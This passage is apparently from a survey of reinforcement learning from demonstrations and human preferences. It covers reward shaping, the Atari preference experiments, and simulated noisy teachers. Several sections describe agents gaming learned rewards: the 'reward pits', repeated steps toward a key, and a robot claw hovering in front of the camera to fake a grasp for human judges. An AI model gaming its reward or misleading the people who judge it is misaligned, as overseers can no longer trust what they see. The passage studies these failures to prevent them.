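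### A potential around the demonstrated moves

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, turned demonstrations into a potential function. An action has a high potential if the expert took the same action in a similar state:

Φ(s, a) = max exp(−‖s − s_d‖² / 2σ)

The maximum is over the recorded states s_d in which the expert took action a. If each state feature runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.2, the potential is 1 at a recorded state, 0.98 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.54 at a distance of 0.5. An action the expert never took has a potential of 0. The bonus is the usual difference in potential, so poor demonstrations don't change the best policy, as long as the agent adds the potential back when it chooses an action.

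They tested how much the quality of the demonstrations matters in a version of Super Mario Bros. There they used the potential only to set the agent's starting values. Each agent saw a single run by one of four demonstrators:

- a poorly trained agent, which averaged 962 points
- a simple program that always went right, sometimes jumping or running, which averaged 1,250
- a human player, who averaged 1,924
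- a nearly optimal agent, which averaged 2,619

The simple program's runs produced the best imitator and the human's runs produced the worst, although only the nearly optimal agent scored higher than the human. People pause to assess the situation and react late, so their moves appear inconsistent and are harder for a classifier to learn than the program's rule, "go right". A demonstrator's score is therefore a poor guide to how well a machine can copy the behaviour. With all four demonstrators, agents that started from the potential and then learned from the game's reward for 1,000 episodes did at least as well as the alternatives. These included imitation, reinforcement learning alone, and HAT, which sets the starting values with a classifier trained on the demonstrations.

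The potential also has a weakness, which appeared when Brys and colleagues had agents balance a pole on a cart, using a demonstrator that made 5% of its moves at random. The potential worked much better than a classifier with short recordings, but worse with the longest ones. A classifier averages out the random moves, while the potential treats every recorded move as equally good, so longer recordings also add more bad examples. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) replaces the formula with a potential that a generative model learns from the demonstrations as a whole.

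### Paying the agent to resemble the expert

Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, penalize the agent for behaving differently from the expert. Their method, POfD, trains a second network to estimate D, the probability that a given state and action came from the agent rather than the demonstrations. The agent then learns from the reward r − λ log D. If λ is 0.1, the agent gets a bonus of 0.01 for a move with D = 0.9 and 0.23 for a more expert-like move with D = 0.1.

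This bonus can change which policy is best because it is not a difference in potential. Suppose the expert's route is worth 10 and a better route is worth 12, but an agent that leaves the expert's route loses 3 in bonuses. The better route then scores 9, so the agent stays with the expert's. It would switch if the loss faded to less than 2.

In practice the agent can still score far higher than the expert. Kang and colleagues gave a simulated two-legged walker one imperfect demonstration, which scored 1,701, and rewarded it with 1 for each unit of distance it moved forward. The walker reached 7,687, while an agent trained with detailed rewards reached 6,717. Methods that only imitated the demonstration tended to score no higher than it.

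Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, show that a penalty of this kind can shift the optimum when the expert is imperfect, and that fading the penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it until the penalty's weight reaches zero. They instead propose a constraint that keeps the states and actions the agent visits within a certain distance of the expert's. Within that limit, only the task reward counts. The limit grows with every update, so it eventually allows a better policy even if that policy is far from the expert's. For example, if the limit grows by 0.2% per update, it doubles about every 350 updates.

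Their hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot that learned from one imperfect demonstration and a sparse reward for moving forward. They scored the results with the simulator's original, more detailed reward.

| Method | Final score |
|---|---|
| The demonstration itself | 1,942 |
| Sparse reward only | −2,333 |
| Imitation only | 968 |
| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | −5,377 |
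| Constant penalty | −3,711 |
| Fading penalty | −117 |
| POfD | −69 |
| Growing limit | 2,646 |

Only the agent with the growing limit did better than the demonstration. The penalty methods scored thousands of points below the demonstration's 1,942, so their agents evidently failed to learn, perhaps because the penalty made training unstable. A shifted optimum can't explain such low scores, because a strong penalty should pull the agent towards the demonstration's score. Jing and colleagues also count Brys and colleagues' method as a penalty, although its potential is designed to leave the optimum unchanged.

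### The game without a human player

The best scores are now much higher than those from 2017 and 2018, and they no longer require a human demonstration. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) use a program that finds demonstrations itself. It runs many copies of the game with mostly random moves. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the position of the surviving copy with the highest score or, if several are tied, from the least familiar of their positions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the routes the program found scored 98,249 points on average.

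Mhammedi and Cohan then trained an agent backwards along these routes, as Salimans and Chen had done with a human recording. The agents averaged 196,312 points, and the best of ten runs reached 263,111, even though the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. Go-Explore, an earlier method that also searches first, had scored 43,791 without game-specific knowledge. In Pitfall the agents averaged 101,972, more than twice the best score by Hester and colleagues' human player. The best human players are still ahead in Montezuma's Revenge, where Salimans and Chen mention expert scores more than ten times their own 71,500.

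The search relies on restoring saved positions, and the game remains hard without them. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns from a single continuous stream of play and discovers reusable skills, such as going down a ladder. It made some of its largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge, but its median score across the ten hardest Atari games was 0.69, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Neither Wayfarer nor any of the agents it was compared with scored above zero in Pitfall.

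### Robots with a few flawed demonstrations

Robotics researchers have developed all of these approaches further. Mhammedi and Cohan applied theirs to a simulated robot hand that sees only camera images and gets a reward only for completing the task. The hand hammered a nail in 100% of trials, opened a door in 98%, and moved a ball to a target in 95%. The search used one extra reward, for first touching the door handle, hammer or ball, but the final training did not.

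The search is unnecessary when a demonstration is available. In *FlashRFCL*, Choi, Tao and Christensen (2026) run a curriculum of starting states on fast simulators. They report that one demonstration per task is enough for a variety of complex robot tasks, and that training is faster than with earlier methods.

On a physical robot, which can't return to a saved position, researchers still mix demonstrations into the replay buffer, as DQfD did. RLPD is a current method of this kind. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on RLPD and IBRL for sparse-reward tasks with simulated and real robot arms. IBRL uses a cloned policy to suggest actions and help estimate their value. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from ten recordings of an expert scooping dry sand. It gives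 a reward only at the end of each scoop, on the grounds that more detailed rewards are hard to design and may encourage poor actions.

*Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) also still rewards resemblance, combining a sparse task reward with a reward for following predicted human movements. When the task was to grasp and lift an object, the sparse reward started only around step 130, and agents trained on it alone failed to learn. Agents trained on both rewards did about as well as those trained on carefully engineered rewards. The relative weight of the task and imitation rewards stays constant, so the robot could keep moving like a human even if its own body allowed a better way to move.

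Two recent methods deal with imperfect demonstrations more directly. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) estimates the value of each state in a handful of demonstrations and uses these estimates as targets for Q-learning. This sped up learning and was robust to changes in the number and quality of the demonstrations, though only in relatively simple environments.

*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) corrects the demonstrations before the agent learns from them. The designer formally specifies what a successful run must do, such as reaching a target while avoiding obstacles, and a program alters each recording to comply, using a rough model of how the robot moves. The corrected recordings are then used to build a potential function. In grid worlds and simulated navigation tasks, agents trained this way did at least as well as agents with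 expert-designed rewards and had trouble with obstacles much less often. The repair fixes only faults that violate the specification. A needlessly long route that meets every requirement stays in the data, and the agent has to learn from the task reward that a shorter one is better.

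## Preferences and demonstrations combined in nine Atari games

For nearly every agent in the previous section, what it learned from a demonstration could be tested against a game score or another task reward. Many tasks have no such reward, and some are also hard to demonstrate. For example, a person can't easily steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but can recognise a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained such a robot to do backflips by spending less than an hour answering 900 questions about which of two short clips was better.

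### From choices to a reward

The clips show the agent's own behaviour and last one to two seconds. The person picks the better one, calls a tie or says that she can't tell, in which case the program discards the pair. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict a reward for each moment of play. Adding up its predictions over the two clips gives two totals, R₁ and R₂. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns these totals into the probability that the person prefers the first clip:

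P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The predicted probability P that the person chooses the first clip depends only on the difference between the totals, just as the predicted result of a chess game depends only on the difference between the players' Elo ratings. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is −log P if the person chose the first clip and −log(1 − P) if they chose the second. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two.

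Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 1.5 for the first clip and 0.5 for the second. The probability that the person prefers the first is then 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. If she does, the loss is 0.31, and the model changes little. If she prefers the second, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is 2.7 times as strong, raising the second total and lowering the first. After many such corrections, the model predicts a high reward for whatever tends to appear in the preferred clips.

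People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is clearly better. If the clips' total predicted rewards differ by 10, a single answer favoring the lower-scoring clip produces a loss of 10, enough to distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. This changes the predicted probability of an answer from P to 0.9P + 0.05 and limits the loss from such an answer to about 3.

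The comparisons don't fully determine the reward. Adding the same amount to the reward at every moment doesn't change the predicted preferences, because the clips are equally long. If one clip is worth 10 points, a perfectly consistent person will prefer the other whether it is worth 11 points or 100, so the model can learn the size of the gap only from comparisons with clips whose values lie in between.

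### Labelling while the agent learns

The agent plays and learns from the predicted rewards while the person compares clips of its recent play and the reward model trains on all the stored answers. In the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons use clips of an untrained agent moving at random. Later clips show better play, so the reward model learns about situations that the random agent never reached.

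Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and took three to five seconds per answer. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human answers per game, the agents improved substantially in most of them but often fell short of agents trained on the score. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to complete the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

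In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers did better than the same kind of agent trained on the score. Points come from overtaking other cars, which an agent driving at random rarely does. The contractors also favoured clips in which the agent was only catching up, so their answers worked like a shaping reward.

### Nine games with the score hidden

People can compare only what the agent does, and in a game like Montezuma's Revenge an untrained agent does almost nothing worth comparing. The first 500 pairs of clips cover about 25,000 steps. If random play earns a reward once in half a million steps, as Salimans and Chen estimated, the chance that at least one of these clips shows a reward is only about 5%. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used demonstrations to bring the agent to more informative situations.

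They started with the recordings of a professional game tester that Hester and colleagues had used. The agent first imitated the tester through the margin loss of DQfD. It then played the game, and a labeller compared clips of its play. After training the reward model on these first comparisons, they trained the agent on the recordings again, this time with predicted rewards. The agent then played 50 million steps, and the labeller compared new clips throughout. The agent could not see the score, which they covered with a black box, and received no signal when a life or a game ended.

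They compared four set-ups:

- imitation of the tester alone
- preferences alone
- demonstrations and preferences
- demonstrations and preferences, plus automatic labels that ranked clips of the tester above clips of the agent's early play

Each set-up with preferences used 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons, not counting the automatic ones. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person can answer 750 an hour, so 6,800 would take about nine hours. The five recorded games of Montezuma's Revenge took about 20 minutes to play. In most experiments, a program gave the answers by checking which clip had earned more points, so that they could run each experiment three times.

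The table shows average scores with 6,800 simulated answers. The agents in the last column learned from the same recordings and the real score.

| Game | Tester | Preferences alone | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
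| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations mattered most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the fewest comparisons outperformed one with six times as many comparisons but no demonstrations. A single recorded game was usually enough for a clear improvement. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

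Ibarz and colleagues describe the agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro, but the comparison was with the tester, who lost at Pong by eight points on average. The Breakout agents also averaged more than the tester's best score of 79, though their results varied widely from run to run. In the other six games, the tester scored much higher than the agents.

The last two columns show how hiding the score affected performance. Agents trained on the real score did better in seven of the nine games, but they received it at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the other agents' experience. The reward model may have been easier to learn from in Pong and Private Eye, where the agents trained on it did better.

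### Where the extra guidance did not help

In Private Eye, preferences made the imitating agent much worse unless the experimenters added the automatic labels. Most pairs of clips in this game contain no reward, so the labeller marks them as ties and the reward model learns little. The automatic labels train it to assign higher reward to the tester's behaviour. They also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but hurt performance in Breakout, where the tester never used the best strategy of tunnelling through the wall and bouncing the ball around behind it. Metz and colleagues similarly learn a reward from demonstrations by ranking each one above a clip of random behaviour. In their tests, this worked better than ranking it above other imperfect play.

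Demonstrations made the agent worse in Enduro. The agent easily outperformed the tester, so the margin loss kept pushing it to imitate the tester's weaker driving.

The agents failed at Seaquest for a different reason. The player's submarine has to surface for air, but they never learned to do this. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of a game with a small penalty, and the extra time to shoot enemies while staying under water outweighed the penalty. The comparisons also did not show how much more a full load of rescued divers is worth than another enemy.

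### What the human labellers rewarded

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiments with demonstrations and preferences using human contractors in place of the program. The results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Each condition had only one human-labelled run, so small differences mean little, but the reward models show what went wrong in those last three games.

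The contractors gave wrong answers between 5% and 10% of the time. These mistakes did little harm in most games but hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where few answers carry any information about reward.

The contractors also judged clips by their own ideas of good play. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying costs no points. The agent became passive, a sensible response to a reward model that punished death and was trained on few examples of success. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, whether or not it scored. The agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose because the restart offered an easy hit. Christiano and colleagues' instructions for Breakout begin with hitting the ball, so if these contractors received them, some of the bias came from the experimenters.

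The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They probably meant this as encouragement, but it produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeats fruitless movements to collect predicted reward. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles had the same problem. Collecting more answers from the same contractors would not remove the pits.

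A labeller's standards may also change as the agent improves, which MacGlashan and colleagues found with their virtual dog. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined moment-to-moment ratings by 50 people who watched agents learn three visual games. The same person often rated similar behaviour very differently. Ji and Chen attribute this to shifting expectations, although inattention would look much the same in their plots. They turn the ratings into preferences by comparing only moments within the same five seconds, when the person's standard has had little time to change. Ten consecutive ratings give 45 pairs, and differences below 5% of the rating scale count as ties. The reward models of all 50 people then vote on each pair. In the harder games, agents trained on the resulting preferences outperformed agents trained on expert-designed rewards. Voting removes errors that differ from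 person to person but would keep a habit most labellers share, such as punishing death in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Agents that exploited a finished reward model

To test whether a reward model from a successful run could train a new agent well, Ibarz and colleagues took the model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward kept rising during training while the actual score collapsed.

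The model had learned from clips of the original agent, so its predictions were reliable only for the kind of play that agent showed. A new agent explores differently and can find situations in which the predicted reward is far too high. Even small timing errors can create such situations. For example, the model might give part of the reward for a key just before the character touches it. This makes no difference over a long stretch of normal play, but an agent can step towards the key and back indefinitely, collecting that partial reward each time.

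Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure when they collected all the labels at the start of training. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

Continued labelling usually solves this problem. Once an exploit becomes common in the agent's play, it appears in the clips, the labeller marks it down and the predicted reward falls. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, though scores sometimes dropped temporarily even with continued labelling.

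This remedy depends on the labeller recognising the exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the 2017 project in which a robot claw was supposed to grasp an object. People judged its attempts from a single camera angle, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. Further comparisons from the same angle would have rewarded the trick again. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

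Unlike the advised agents in earlier sections, these Atari agents had no task reward to correct a mistake, and they were improving by the only measure they had. Only the experimenters could see the score collapse. In a task with no score, the experimenters would have had to watch the agent play to notice the problem.

### Adding learned preferences to a sparse reward

If a task already has a reward, even a sparse one, preferences can guide the agent without defining its goal. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use preferences this way for simulated robot arms that open doors, press buttons and use kitchen appliances. The arm receives a reward of 1 for each step on which the object is where it should be, and 0 otherwise. A vision language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, replaces the human judge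 and chooses which of two images better matches a written description of the goal. Its choices are used to train a reward model r with the Bradley-Terry formula, where each image counts as a clip of length one.

The simplest way to use r would be to add it to the task reward, but errors in r can then make the wrong behavior earn more. Suppose r wrongly gives 2 to a claw hovering in front of a drawer and 0.5 to an open drawer. The arm would earn 2 per step for hovering and 1.5 for keeping the drawer open (1 from the task reward plus 0.5 from r), so it would hover.

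Müller and Kudenko use r as a potential instead. They squeeze it into the range from 0 to 0.9 with

Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r(s)))

and pay the agent the usual difference, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). In the example, hovering has a potential of 0.79 and the open drawer one of 0.56. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving from the first to the second costs the arm 0.24 once. After that it earns about 0.99 per step, while continued hovering earns slightly less than nothing. The mistaken preference makes the right move look worse at first but can't make hovering the better plan.

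Ng and colleagues' theorem implies that the policies that are best for the sparse reward remain best whatever the vision language model answers, as long as the potential is 0 when an episode ends. As with any potential, the agent may still fail to find one of these policies.

The potential sped up learning in all five main tasks compared with the sparse reward alone. Adding a learned reward directly worked about as well in two tasks but interfered with learning in the other three. In the button-pressing task, only 59% of the answers were correct, but the agent still learned faster than with a reward that people had designed for the task. When Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that got every comparison wrong, the agent started more slowly but still learned to open the door.

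Preferences can also help when the reward is sparse, without the need for a reward model. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2024), the annotator keeps a collection of the best attempts so far. Each update first improves the agent's policy on the task reward, then shifts it towards the states visited in those attempts. The paper gives a theoretical bound on the improvement in performance. This is a weaker guarantee than policy invariance, because the second step may pull the agent away from the best policy.

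Policy invariance is only desirable if the task reward is right. If a designer has left something out, such as keeping a safe distance from people, and wants preferences to supply it, the best policy has to change. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a learned human reward to the task reward in a weighted sum for this purpose, and evaluates the resulting behaviour partly on safety. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to learn a correction to a human-written reward. Its training loss discourages changes except where the written reward is too high for behaviour that people disliked. This limits how much of the goal the labellers can change, but where they do change it, the agent has no other reward that would expose their mistakes.

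## Simulated teachers who misjudge which behaviour is better

The contractors in the Atari experiments made random slips and also shared some mistaken ideas of good play, and the experimenters could not vary one kind of error while holding the other fixed. A simulated teacher makes this possible. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote a program that compares clips using a task's true reward and makes mistakes of a chosen kind. The agent learns only from the program's answers, and its performance is then scored using the true reward.

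### Six teachers

The program first adds up the true reward in each of the two clips. It skips the pair if both totals are below a threshold, and declares a tie if they are very close. Otherwise it recalculates the totals, multiplying each reward by γ once for every step between it and the end of the clip. It then multiplies both totals by a number β, which sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip, and picks the first clip with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model. Finally, it reverses its answer with probability ε. Changing one setting at a time gives six teachers.

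| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Noisy | β = 1 | Errs more often when the totals are close |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Gets 10% of answers wrong, however clear the difference |
| Skipping | Skip threshold above 0 | Discards pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Tie-declaring | Tie threshold above 0 | Calls clips with similar totals equal |
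| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Gives most weight to the end of each clip |

The noisy teacher makes more mistakes when the two clips are closer in total reward. She picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1, but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5. The two thresholds are each a tenth of the agent's current average reward over the length of a clip, so they rise as the agent improves.

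Lee and colleagues used four simulated tasks: walking with a two-legged robot, walking with a four-legged robot, pressing a button with a robot arm, and sweeping an object into place with the arm. They trained agents ten times in each setting with two methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' method with PPO as the learner. PEBBLE, which some of Lee's group had developed earlier, changes Christiano's method in two ways. The agent first explores with a bonus for unfamiliar states, so that its clips differ enough to be worth comparing. It also learns from old experience in a replay buffer, and recomputes the reward of every stored move whenever the reward model changes. To make the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the exploration phase too.

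PEBBLE did better in most tasks, especially with the robot arm. Both methods learned fairly well from the perfect teacher and from those that skipped comparisons or declared ties, but often did poorly with the mistaken and noisy teachers. Treating every answer as 95% rather than 100% certain barely helped, an adjustment similar to Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers.

In the harder tasks, such as four-legged walking, agents did better when the teacher skipped pairs or declared ties than when it answered perfectly. This is probably because the perfect teacher has to name a winner even when one clip earns 20.0 and the other 20.1. The reward model treats this answer like any other, so it learns a clear gap between two clips that are almost equally good, whereas a tie would give it more accurate information.

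In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later tested PEBBLE with several of these teachers, using five runs each. The walking scores are total rewards, and the other scores are success rates.

| Task | Perfect | Tie-declaring | Skipping | Short-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Four-legged walking | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Pressing a button | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
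| Hammering | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |

The teachers that declared ties or skipped comparisons again led to higher scores in the harder tasks, but results varied too much between the five runs to establish the difference. When the teacher's mistake rate rose from 10% to 30%, PEBBLE's score fell from 749 to 431 in two-legged walking and from 93% to 22% in button pressing, even though it received twice as many answers at the higher rate.

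All of B-Pref's tasks have dense rewards, meaning that nearly every step earns something. Lee and colleagues chose them so that the difficulty of exploration would not affect the comparison. The results may not carry over to sparse rewards, where most clips earn 0. B-Pref's perfect teacher picks the second clip when two clips have equal total reward, so on a sparse task most of its answers would be arbitrary. The option to skip a pair or declare a tie would then matter much more.

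### Why short-sightedness is a bias

Suppose two clips each last ten steps. The first clip's only reward is 3, at the first step, and the second clip's only reward is 2, at the last step. The short-sighted teacher multiplies the early reward by 0.9 nine times, which reduces it to 3 × 0.9⁹ = 1.16, so the teacher prefers the second clip. It gives the same wrong answer every time. The mistaken teacher gets this question wrong only 10% of the time, so asking it repeatedly and taking the majority answer would usually correct the error.

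Yet short-sightedness did little harm in most of Cheng and colleagues' tests, probably for two reasons. First, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight, but when a robot walks steadily they usually look much like the first forty. Second, the clips come from random points in the agent's experience, so an event that falls early in one clip falls late in another. Because the reward model has to give the event a single value, part of the bias averages out.

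Neither reason applies if every clip shows a complete attempt and the important event always comes early. A robot that scratches the table while picking up a cup, then sets the cup down neatly, would get good judgements every time. The harm from a bias in the answers therefore depends on how the experimenter cuts the clips.

### Filtering suspect answers

RIME tries to find wrong answers by comparing them with the reward model's predictions. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early in training a wrong answer usually fits these predictions badly. RIME drops answers that fit badly, using a threshold that starts lenient and becomes stricter. If the model gives an answer a probability of less than one in a thousand, RIME reverses it instead. A poor model would filter poorly, so Cheng and colleagues first train it to predict the exploration bonus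 rather than starting it from random values.

When a random 30% of the simulated teacher's answers were wrong, this raised PEBBLE's score in two-legged walking from 431 to 741 and its success rate in button pressing from 22% to 80%. Five students with no background in robotics also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' 100 answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row. Some of these disagreements may have been differences of taste, since the experts' function is only one description of a good backflip.

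RIME's filter works if the right answers follow a pattern and the wrong ones are exceptions to it. Suppose 80% of the answers about one kind of situation wrongly favour the faster clip. The model learns to favour speed there, so the correct 20% conflict with its predictions. RIME would then drop or reverse the answers that were needed to correct the model.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment*, by Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), separates the clips in the compared pairs into a preferred group and a rejected group, without judging individual answers. It trains a network to summarise what distinguishes the two groups, then rewards new behaviour according to its similarity to the summary of the preferred group. A few misplaced clips hardly change that summary. On one dataset of a hopping robot, reversing 20% of the human answers lowered the agent's score only from 85 to 83, while the score of a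 method that fits a reward to the pairs fell from 74 to 50. Across six tasks with four error rates each, the similarity method beat the pair-based one in 16 of 24 cases.

The method is robust, but its piles don't record which clips were compared. A good clip that lost to an excellent one goes in the rejected pile, and a poor clip that beat a terrible one goes in the preferred pile. Rajaram and colleagues recommend the method for error-prone labellers and acknowledge that fitting the pairs can work better when the answers are accurate. Like RIME, the method needs most answers to be right, and they tested it only with randomly reversed answers.

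### Errors that depend on the behaviour

People's mistakes are rarely spread evenly across questions. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) built simulated teachers that misjudge particular kinds of pairs, and tested RIME with them on three simulated walking and running tasks. Some teachers confuse clips that look alike. Others make mistakes when the clips differ greatly in the forces at the robot's joints, which can make the motion look unstable. A third group answers wrongly when the reward model predicts nearly equal total rewards for both clips. The table shows the average reward over five runs with 30% wrong answers.

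| Pairs the teacher gets wrong | Two-legged walking | Cheetah running | Four-legged walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Nearly equal predicted totals | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements and predicted totals | 369 | 295 | 156 |

In two-legged walking, RIME performed at least as well with all these teachers as with random errors. In the other two tasks, it did worse with each of them than with random errors. Errors are hard to filter out when the model's predictions for the two behaviours are nearly equal, because a wrong answer then doesn't contradict a strong prediction. Such pairs are also common in practice. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE learned best when it queried the pairs for which its reward models were least certain, although these pairs were more often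 ties.

Filtering often did not help. Li and colleagues compared RIME, which uses a filter, with PEBBLE and two other methods that do not. RIME was not the best method in 94% of the cheetah settings, 63% of the two-legged ones and 56% of the four-legged ones.

A teacher's error rate is therefore a poor measure of how much its errors harm learning. A small vision language model that compared images of a pole on a cart was wrong 46% of the time, but mostly when the images were nearly the same. The agent it taught still learned to balance the pole fairly well, scoring −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent whose teacher made the same share of errors at random. In a harder task with a robot arm and a football, models of three sizes were wrong 30% to 46% of the time, and no agent succeeded.

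These simulated teachers are unreliable about certain pairs, but unlike the contractors who rewarded hitting the ball in Pong, they don't consistently favour one kind of behaviour. Their errors therefore do not define a clear alternative goal.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing an expert

If answers come from several people and each answer carries a name, the learner can look for patterns in each person's errors. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, by Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), adds a trust value α for each expert to the Bradley-Terry model. If R₁ and R₂ are the clips' total predicted rewards, the probability that an expert prefers the first clip becomes

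P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R₁ − R₂)))

If the first clip is better by 2, an expert with α = 1 prefers it 88% of the time, one with α = 0 half the time and one with α = −1 12% of the time. Training adjusts the trust values and the reward model together. A negative value means the expert usually picks the worse clip, so the learner can reverse her answers and use them. Griffith and colleagues' agent could also learn from a trainer who was always wrong, but someone had to tell it how reliable she was.

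The formula has an awkward symmetry. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the predicted answers the same. The data therefore fit two stories equally well, one in which three experts are honest and the fourth is perverse, and one in which the fourth is right and the other three are perverse. Hosseini and colleagues break the symmetry by starting the reward at zero and trusting everyone equally, so the majority determines the first step. In tests without an agent, they ran 200 trials for each mixture of four experts:

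| Experts | Correct reward, starting from zero | Correct reward, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 answering at random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, the method found the correct reward about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones. The number of experts who answered at random made little difference, except when the reliable and reversed groups were nearly equal in size.

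They then added the trust values to PEBBLE and trained simulated robots with three reliable experts and one reversed one. In the sweeping task, the robot arm succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME reached about half the new method's success rate, and the original PEBBLE stayed near zero. RIME was at a disadvantage because its filter doesn't take into account which expert gave each answer. A consistently reversed expert was often more useful than one who answered at random. With two reliable experts, two random ones and a reversed one, a two-legged robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons. When a third random expert replaced the reversed one, the robot scored 263.

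The method requires a reliable majority, experts whose tendencies stay the same, and a goal they all share. A single trust value can't describe an expert who is right about speed but consistently wrong about safety. Her many good answers would earn her high trust, which would also apply to her bad ones. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that a minority may disagree because it wants something different. Reversing its answers would then treat its legitimate wishes as evidence for the opposite.

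### Several reward models for conflicting judges

Judges who apply different criteria can disagree without anyone making a mistake. One may care about a robot's balance and another about its speed, and a single reward model has to be a compromise between them. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward models together and blends their outputs with weights that depend on the clip. An extra term in the training loss keeps any one model from dominating the blend.

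They used answers from 100 crowd workers to train simulated walking, running and hopping robots. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, the blend averaged 84.3 and a single model of the same design averaged 77.4. A version of RIME scored 67.3, but it used a simpler reward model that judges each step separately, so the difference does not measure the value of filtering alone. In a large maze with a sparse reward, the blend scored 44.8 and the single model 36.8.

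The blend's advantage over the single model depends on real disagreement among the judges. With answers from only ten people, the two did about equally well on the walking, running and hopping tasks, and the blend's lead grew as Yuan and colleagues added more people. In arm tasks where the judges largely agreed, such as closing a window, the blend had no advantage. The filter also had little or no benefit in the arm tasks, perhaps because it discarded borderline comparisons that people had answered honestly.

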